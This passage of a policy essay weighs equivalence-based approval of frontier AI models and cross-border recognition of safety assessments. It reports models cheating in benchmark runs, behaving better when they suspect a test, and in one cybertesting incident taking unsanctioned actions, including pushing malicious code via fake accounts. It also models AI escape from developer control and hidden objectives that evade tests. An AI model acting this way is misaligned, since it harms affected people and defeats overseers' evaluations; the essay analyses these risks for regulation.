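At the other extreme, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Differences this large cannot be due to chance. The small differences could be, because an analyst would need about 8,000 independent runs of each model to distinguish rates of 0.8 and 1.1 per cent with the usual confidence.

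A rate per attempt also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If attempts were independent and nobody blocked the account, 50 attempts would have about a 51 per cent chance of breaking Astra's chemical safeguards (1 − 0.986⁵⁰) and about a 95 per cent chance of breaking Neon's. The fourfold difference on one attempt shrinks to less than twofold over 50. Whether two models have equivalent safeguards therefore depends partly on how quickly their developers notice and ban an attacker, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

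The choice of benchmark also matters. In Gray Swan's results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another group's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. A regulator who required the new model to be "at least equivalent" would have to specify the test in advance, or each developer would choose the test that favoured its own model.

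### When a model suspects a test

Test results predict a model's behaviour in use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators looked for it inside their models as well as in what the models wrote. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

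A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. The researcher who writes as peralice tested models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one artificial task.

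This undermines one of the main strengths of comparison, which is that errors common to both systems largely cancel out. An error due to test awareness does not cancel if the newer model is better at recognising tests. Suppose two models both cheat in 2 per cent of runs when they suspect a test and in 10 per cent when they do not. The reference model suspects a test in 10 per cent of runs and the new one in 80 per cent. Their measured rates are

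- reference: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%;
- new model: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

The new model seems to cheat less than half as often as the other, but if neither model treats ordinary use as a test, both will cheat in 10 per cent of runs.

A model's mistaken belief about testing can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of those nine runs the model used fake accounts to press a real software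 developer to approve malicious code.

AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows it thought the situation was simulated.

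Newer models behaved better in these investigations, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Until somebody can separate the two, a regulator should give less weight to a good result than to a bad one, because a new model that does better than its reference may only have recognised the test. A result worse than the reference is still a clear reason to refuse the new model.

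### Trying the French conditions on a new model

If a developer wants to release a new model and proposes its previous model as the reference system, the outcome depends on how much has changed.

| French condition | Small update of an assessed model | Much more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable reference | Usually passes | Fails for new abilities |
| Two years of favourable record | Fails | Fails |
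| Exhaustive list of differences | Possible for tools and safeguards, not for the effects of retraining | Fails |
| Settled rules of the art | Passes in part | Fails for new risks |

A *comparable reference* has to provide similar services, but a new model may do things no earlier model could. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models broke into it, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Sol cannot be the reference for that ability because its safeguards never had to contain such an ability.

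As with trams, the developer could address this by comparing function by function. It could compare the new model with the old one on medical advice, for example, and prepare a separate risk analysis for attacks on company networks. It would also have to compare complete systems, including filters, monitoring and access rules. AISI ran its cyber tests with safeguards off and warns that the results do not reflect public use.

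Almost no frontier model has the *two-year record*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and by November researchers were testing Fable 5.2. A model with two years of service would be too old to be a useful reference for what a new one can do.

A regulator could count use instead of time. Popular models have far more users than any tram line, so common harms should appear within weeks. Suppose a model has handled three billion conversations, and its developer would detect 1 per cent of the cases of some harm. If it has detected none, then with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is at most

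3 ÷ (0.01 × 3,000,000,000) = 1 in 10 million conversations.

That still allows 300 undetected cases, so the quality of monitoring matters as much as the amount of use. Even billions of conversations provide almost no evidence about an attack that only a few dozen people would ever attempt.

A developer could collect this record in stages, first from use by its own staff, then by a limited group of customers, then by the public. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and they cite research suggesting that companies may have few rules for that stage. Internal use would therefore count as a favourable record only if the developer logged incidents and let outsiders examine the logs.

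The word "favourable" is also a problem, because the French rule counts near-accidents against a record and, applied literally, could exclude every current model. All five models that AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests did cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked afterwards they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. AISI defined cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, and its automated monitor may have missed some cases. A workable substitute for the French rule would grade incidents by severity and require evidence that the developer had fixed the cause.

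An *exhaustive list of differences* is the condition that fails most clearly. A developer can list changes in the training data, the training method, the tools and the safeguards. But training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can tell by inspecting those adjustments what they will do. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 responded differently to the benchmark warning, which no list of components would have shown. An outsider found the difference by experiment after the release.

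More testing cannot complete the list, because a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same record as a model that has no such objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain this in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model has an ability, or that its bias stays within certain bounds, but not that it has no hidden aims.

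Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, including comparisons before and after training. One technique is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In research they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Those researchers had access to the model's internals, which independent assessors usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter alone.

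For a frontier model, the closest substitute for the French list would combine a record of everything the developer changed, the same tests on both models, internal comparisons and an independent review of all three. This would still be incomplete. Because some differences may not be found, the developer should have to show that the new model is safer than the reference by some margin, not just "at least equivalent".

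If the developer changes a filter or adds a tool but leaves the model's parameters alone, the list is much shorter. The developer would still have to test how the model uses the new tool, but would not have to ask whether the model itself had changed.

*Settled rules of the art* exist for the process of managing risk, but hardly any exist for technical questions, such as how much a safeguard must block or how thoroughly testers should try to draw out a dangerous ability. Safety practices can also weaken over time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments that had weakened without clear justification, and the Future of Life Institute's experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. If current practice set the baseline, each weakened commitment would lower the standard for every developer.

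An independent body could prevent this by publishing a dated list of the best safeguards in use, much as SaferAI's researchers did for written commitments. The body would add better practices as they appeared and remove one only on evidence that it did not work, not because a company had dropped it. Developers would complain that some practices suit one company's products and not another's, so the list would need to let them show, as the French system does, that a different measure is just as good. The list would also need revising every few months, whereas a metro builder can work to the same frozen standards for years.

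### Could different catastrophic risks offset one another?

Even if a developer satisfied all four conditions, applying the word "globally" would still require deciding whether a reduction in one kind of harm can offset an increase in another. Ziosi and colleagues list economic, physical, social and rights-based harms among the risks of frontier AI, and doubt that these have a common measure.

Suppose a new model is expected to cause 10 more deaths from biological attacks and $100 million less damage from cyberattacks each year. The two changes cancel out if the regulator values a life at $10 million, so the model passes at any value up to that and fails at any higher one. Koessler and colleagues consider such trade-offs a matter for society, which is a good reason not to let the developer choose the value.

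The cyberattack estimate is also more reliable than the biological one, because cyberattacks are common enough to leave data, while the biological figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The French ban on accepting more disasters in exchange for fewer everyday accidents addresses a similar imbalance. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not use a fall in online scams to justify giving more help with biological weapons. French regulators allow the opposite trade for trams, accepting more everyday accidents in exchange for fewer disasters. For AI, that trade would rest on a claimed fall in catastrophic risk that nobody can verify, so a regulator has reason to forbid both trades.

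Cyber risk and loss of control are also difficult to trade against each other because better hacking skills can raise both. Suppose a model tries to evade its developer's control in 2 of every 1,000 long tasks and succeeds in 10 per cent of those attempts, so it escapes in 2 of every 10,000 tasks. Its successor tries half as often, but its better hacking skills raise the success rate to 40 per cent, so it escapes in 4 of every 10,000 tasks. A developer that counted fewer attempts as a gain and better hacking as a separate loss could conclude that the two cancelled out, even though the risk of escape had doubled.

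Offsetting is easier to defend within one type of risk. A model might give criminals more help with fraudulent emails but less with breaking into networks, and an analyst could express both in money lost. A developer might also argue that a model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them. This gain depends on defenders acting before attackers do, so a regulator should count it only after defenders have repaired the flaws.

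The safest version of GALE for frontier AI would therefore require the new model to be no worse than the old one on any catastrophic risk, and would allow offsetting only within a risk that has a common unit. Other industries already have separate limits. American oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools and hospitals. The drawback is that a model that greatly reduced biological risk but slightly increased cyber risk would fail, even if nearly everyone would prefer it to the old one. A regulator could allow an exception in such a case if it published the estimates and its reasons.

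## Could one approval of a frontier AI model count in several jurisdictions?

At the end of 2026, neither the EU nor the United States approves frontier models before release, so other jurisdictions have little to recognise. Developers there assess their own models, publish documents and report incidents. Three American states have clauses that accept only federal rules as equivalent. A regulator could still save a lot of work by using another jurisdiction's test results, as long as it decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

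### What developers must do in each jurisdiction

The EU comes closest to requiring a full safety assessment before release. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises what developers agree to when they sign the Code of Practice. A developer confirms its safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. It then identifies the systemic risks, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and gives independent evaluators free access. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

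The developer makes that finding itself, using criteria it chose. The AI Office receives the results, but the developer does not need the office's permission to release the model.

California relies more on publication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The law gives no official the power to approve or refuse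 a release.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold most of the expertise, and it gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

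The first version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, went further. It banned the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required annual audits. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments in March removed both provisions and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, large developers will need a current disclosure statement on file with the state's regulator before they can build, release or run frontier models there. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety.

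Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. A good report would therefore show that the developer followed its framework, which is weaker than showing that its model is safe enough.

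President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary federal arrangement. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to plan for the government to have access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

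China is the main exception. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, companies complete the filing before they launch a chatbot publicly. Much of the assessment concerns what the chatbot may say, including about politics, so it would be of limited use to a foreign regulator worried about biological weapons.

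| Jurisdiction | Main duties | Official approval before release | Foreign or federal rules accepted instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | Assess risks, report to the AI Office | No | None for frontier models |
| California | Publish framework and reports, report incidents | No | Federal, for incident reporting |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California, plus ownership statement | No | Federal, for incident reporting |
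| Illinois, from 2027 and 2028 | As in California, plus annual audit | No | Federal, if risk assessment and audits also match |
| US federal government | Voluntary early access | No | None |
| China | Security assessment and filing for public services | In practice, yes | None in the 2023 measures |

### How the American equivalence clauses work

California's clause takes effect in steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standards for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
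2. A developer tells the office that it will follow the federal standard instead.
3. While it meets that standard, it counts as complying with California's duty to report incidents. If it fails to meet the standard, it breaks California law.
4. If the federal standard no longer meets the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

This clause is well designed because a public body judges equivalence before any developer relies on it, and developers must always follow at least one of the two sets of rules. A developer that chooses to follow a voluntary federal guideline also becomes legally bound by it in California.

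But the clause covers very little. Suppose the federal government required developers to assess catastrophic risks and to report incidents within 10 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. California could accept the reporting rule, because 10 days is stricter than its own 15. The developer would still have to publish its framework and its report on each model under state law. New York could not accept even the reporting rule, because its normal deadline is 72 hours.

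California may also be unaware of some incidents, since a federal rule can qualify without requiring any report to the state. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send its regulator copies of their federal reports when they file them. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services decides which federal rules qualify, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Illinois applies the idea to more of its law and sets a stricter condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a federal standard must require third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. The voluntary federal arrangement could not meet that condition.

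None of the three clauses accepts compliance with another state's law or with the EU Code. This matters less among the states than it might, because they have copied each other's definitions and core duties. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a de facto national standard. A developer can prepare largely the same documents for all three states, then handle differences such as the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois.

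The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have recognised other regimes much more freely. A developer would not have been liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could have met those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. The bill would also have counted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework as compliance with its own. Illinois enacted a different bill in July.

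The February bill shows the risks of loose drafting. It named no official to decide whether another state's framework was similar enough, so the question would probably have reached a court only after a disaster. It also protected developers that agreed to be bound by the EU's requirements, whether or not they kept that promise. The federal route required access for testing but no particular result, so a developer whose model did badly could have received the same protection as one whose model did well.

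Congress could make the state clauses irrelevant. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) reports that a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the independent organisations that audit large frontier developers. Even without a common safety standard, licensing would let a regulator trust an auditor's competence without investigating it first.

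Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to assess high-risk AI systems. It is a precedent for frontier models but does not cover them, because they do not go through that assessment procedure.

### Proposals for recognising assessments across borders

Researchers have variously proposed recognising a country's regulation as a whole, its test results, a private certificate, or tests that several governments run together.

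In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose certifying jurisdictions instead of firms. An international organisation would judge equivalence by checking whether each country's oversight of AI meets agreed minimum standards. Countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and restrict exports of specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

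This would avoid an international review of every model, and certificates would not expire whenever a developer released a new model. But a competent regulator can still miss a dangerous product, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The penalty would also be hard to use against the countries that matter most. If the organisation found American oversight inadequate, other governments would have to choose between blocking a large part of world trade and ignoring the finding. The penalty is a more credible threat against a small country that tries to attract developers with weak rules.

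Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, proposes that countries keep different laws but make their measurements comparable. Government AI safety institutes would test models to international standards and recognise each other's results. Park prefers this to a central UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He would also have countries regulate AI by what it does, for example by aiming for safety in autonomous systems and limits on misuse in generative ones.

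Park's proposal relies mainly on the shared standard to judge equivalence. If two institutes use the same method to measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, neither has to decide whether the other country's law is as good as its own. Each country's law would determine the consequences of a bad result, so one country could ban a model that another allowed with stronger safeguards. But the standards have to exist first, and tests for frontier models go out of date faster than international committees usually work.

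Certification could also connect regimes that have little else in common. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for standards bodies and international organisations that begins with coherence and faster standards, then makes certification and assurance the "unifying layer". An accredited organisation could check a developer against a published standard, and each regulator would decide which of its own requirements the certificate satisfied. If the developer later failed the standard, the certifier would withdraw the certificate, and every regulator that relied on it would have to respond.

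This would help companies that, as Faveri and colleagues observe, do not know which rules to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. But if developers chose and paid the certifiers, certifiers would have a reason to be lenient, so regulators would need the power to remove their accreditation. The plan is also slow. Its part for governments schedules work on verification systems for years two to four and cross-border integration for years three to five, and developers would release several generations of models in that time.

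Of the proposals, joint testing has been tried the most. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes worked together to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When institutes run tests together, they settle disagreements about method beforehand, so nobody has to decide later whether one country's test was as good as another's. But neither institute was licensing the models, so a bad result would not by itself have stopped a release. Joint testing produces evidence that several governments can trust, but each government still needs a law specifying how to act on it.

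### A model assessed in Europe and offered elsewhere

Suppose a developer has assessed a model under the EU Code and released it in Europe. It now wants to offer the model in country B, where a hypothetical law requires each new model to be at least as safe overall as the models the regulator has already accepted. The developer sends the regulator its complete EU file.

| Evidence in the EU file | What country B can reuse | What country B still needs |
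|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Most results, if the version is the same | Repeats of a small sample |
| Tests of safeguards | Results for languages and products also used in B | Tests in local languages, with the filters used in B |
| Outside evaluators' reports | The findings, if B accepts their independence | A check of their access and conflicts of interest |
| Estimates of harm | The method | New estimates for B's users, attackers and infrastructure |
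| Record of incidents | The whole record | Prompt notice of new incidents |
| The developer's finding that the risk is acceptable | Nothing | The regulator's own decision |

The model's abilities transfer best because they are largely the same wherever it runs. If it can find a flaw in a hospital's software in Lyon, it can find the same flaw in country B. Safeguards are more sensitive to local conditions. Suppose they stop 99 per cent of harmful requests in the languages tested for the EU, but only 90 per cent in B's main language, which accounts for 80 per cent of such requests there. The share that gets through in B is

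0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%,

about eight times the European figure. If the same requests get past the safeguards of B's reference model 4 per cent of the time, the new model fails. The developer could improve its filters until they stop 97 per cent of requests in the local language. The share would then fall to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1% = 2.6%, and the model would pass on this point without repeating a single test of its abilities.

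The regulator also has to find out what the developer's claims mean. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that organisations lack standard terms, so one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. They recommend breaking a safety case into claims, evidence for each claim, and arguments that connect the two. If the developer claims that "the model resists misuse", the regulator could then see whether the evidence is a test with a thousand attacks, an expert's opinion or a record of use by customers. It could accept the first and ask for more support for the others.

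Country B cannot adopt the developer's conclusion, because under the Code the developer compared the risk with criteria it had chosen, and B's law requires a comparison with other models in B. Even if the developer used the Code's shorter route for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, B may never have accepted that reference model.

### What happens when the developer updates the model

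An update can make the file outdated within weeks. Suppose the developer updates the model every six weeks and country B takes ten weeks to review it. By the time B approves a version, the developer has replaced it in Europe. People in B would have to use an old version, possibly with known security flaws, or a new one that nobody in B has reviewed.

Faster reviews would help, but the regulator could also match its work to the size of the change:

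- if the developer only strengthens a filter, it notifies the regulator and supplies its test results;
- if it retrains the model, it repeats the main tests of abilities and safeguards, including those in local languages;
- if it adds a new ability or tool, it prepares a new risk analysis for that addition and for the ways it could affect the rest of the system.

Regulators would need to agree on these categories, because at present a developer may decide for itself which changes count. Under SB 53, the developer's own framework describes how it determines whether a model has been "substantially modified" and so needs a new report. An update that leads to a new assessment in one jurisdiction could therefore go unreported in another.

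Businesses that build on the model have a further problem because, as Lee and colleagues point out, they often depend on a model that another company can change without notice. A medical software firm in country B might show that its product is safe, then find a month later that the model inside it behaves differently. The regulator could require the developer to keep approved versions available for a fixed period and to announce replacements in advance.

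As with medical devices, a country that accepts another's approval also has to learn of any withdrawal. If the developer withdraws the model in Europe, country B should suspend its acceptance until its regulator has looked at the reason. California's clause has a similar safeguard for rules, since a federal standard loses its status once it stops being equivalent.

### What recognition would save

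Few people can test whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons or would try to escape control. Singer and colleagues conclude that even California, where many of the leading developers are based, needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. They also expect many governments to want confidence that a model has been appropriately tested before they allow its release. If each government repeats all the tests, they will all need the same few experts.

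Suppose five jurisdictions each want an assessment of 20 major models a year, and a full assessment takes an expert team six weeks. They need 5 × 20 × 6 = 600 team-weeks. If the world has ten qualified teams that each work 45 weeks a year, only 450 team-weeks are available. If instead one jurisdiction does the full assessment of each model and the other four each spend a week on local conditions, the total falls to 20 × (6 + 4) = 200 team-weeks. The teams could spend some of the remaining 250 on new tests or on models already in use, which would probably improve safety more than a fifth copy of the same assessment.

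Developers would also save time. Smaller countries might gain the most, because a company is more likely to skip a small market than to go through a long separate review for it.

### What separate reviews protect against

Recognising other jurisdictions' approvals could encourage developers to choose the laxest regulator. Faveri and colleagues call this "venue shopping" and propose overlapping rules partly to prevent it. If five jurisdictions each accept any approval from the other four, a developer needs only one, so the most lenient regulator sets the standard for all five. Without recognition, a developer that wants to operate in all five has to satisfy the strictest. Jurisdictions would therefore need a common minimum standard before accepting each other's approvals. Accepting only each other's test results is less dangerous, since a lenient regulator's decision has no force elsewhere.

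With a single review, one mistake can also spread to every country. If an expert team misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, and a second team with the same miss rate works independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent will get past both. But if both teams use the same tests, and those tests overlook 10 per cent of dangerous models whoever runs them, about 11 per cent will get past both, even though each team still misses 20 per cent in total. Much of the benefit of a second review therefore comes from using different methods. A second country would waste most of its effort by repeating the first country's tests, but might find what they missed by trying something new for a week.

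Relying on the same tests everywhere is a bigger problem for frontier models than for most products, because a model that recognises a standard test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. If every institute used the same published tests, developers could also train their models to do well on them, even unintentionally. International standards should fix how institutes report and check results, but let each institute design some of its own tests and keep them private.

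Secrecy is a practical obstacle. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state may share incident reports with its legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but SB 53 does not mention foreign regulators. American agencies are also developing a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. An American official might be able to tell a European regulator that a model had passed its tests, but not what the tests were.

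A regulator should not accept a result like that as proof of equivalence, because it cannot check whether the test covered the danger it is worried about. Governments could agree to let a few cleared experts from each side examine the evidence. If that is impossible, the second country has to run its own tests. The developer can make this easier by giving the second country the same access to the model that the first had.

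Jurisdictions also differ over which risks matter. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 1,000 separate frauds that cost $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public security or on society as a whole, so a European assessment might count the same frauds. An assessment that covers only California's list would miss some risks that count in the EU.

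Baselines also differ. California's definition excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers build products on. A developer there therefore cannot dismiss a danger by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot already provides the same information. If another jurisdiction accepted that argument, California could not rely on its finding of low added risk, although the underlying tests could still be useful.

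For now, these differences make reliance a better choice than mutual recognition. A second regulator can accept well-documented tests from abroad, add its own tests where local conditions or methods differ, and apply its own standard to the results. Full recognition could reasonably start with minor updates to a model that both regulators have already accepted. Both would be comparing the same two versions, and a mistake would be easier to reverse than one about an entirely new model.
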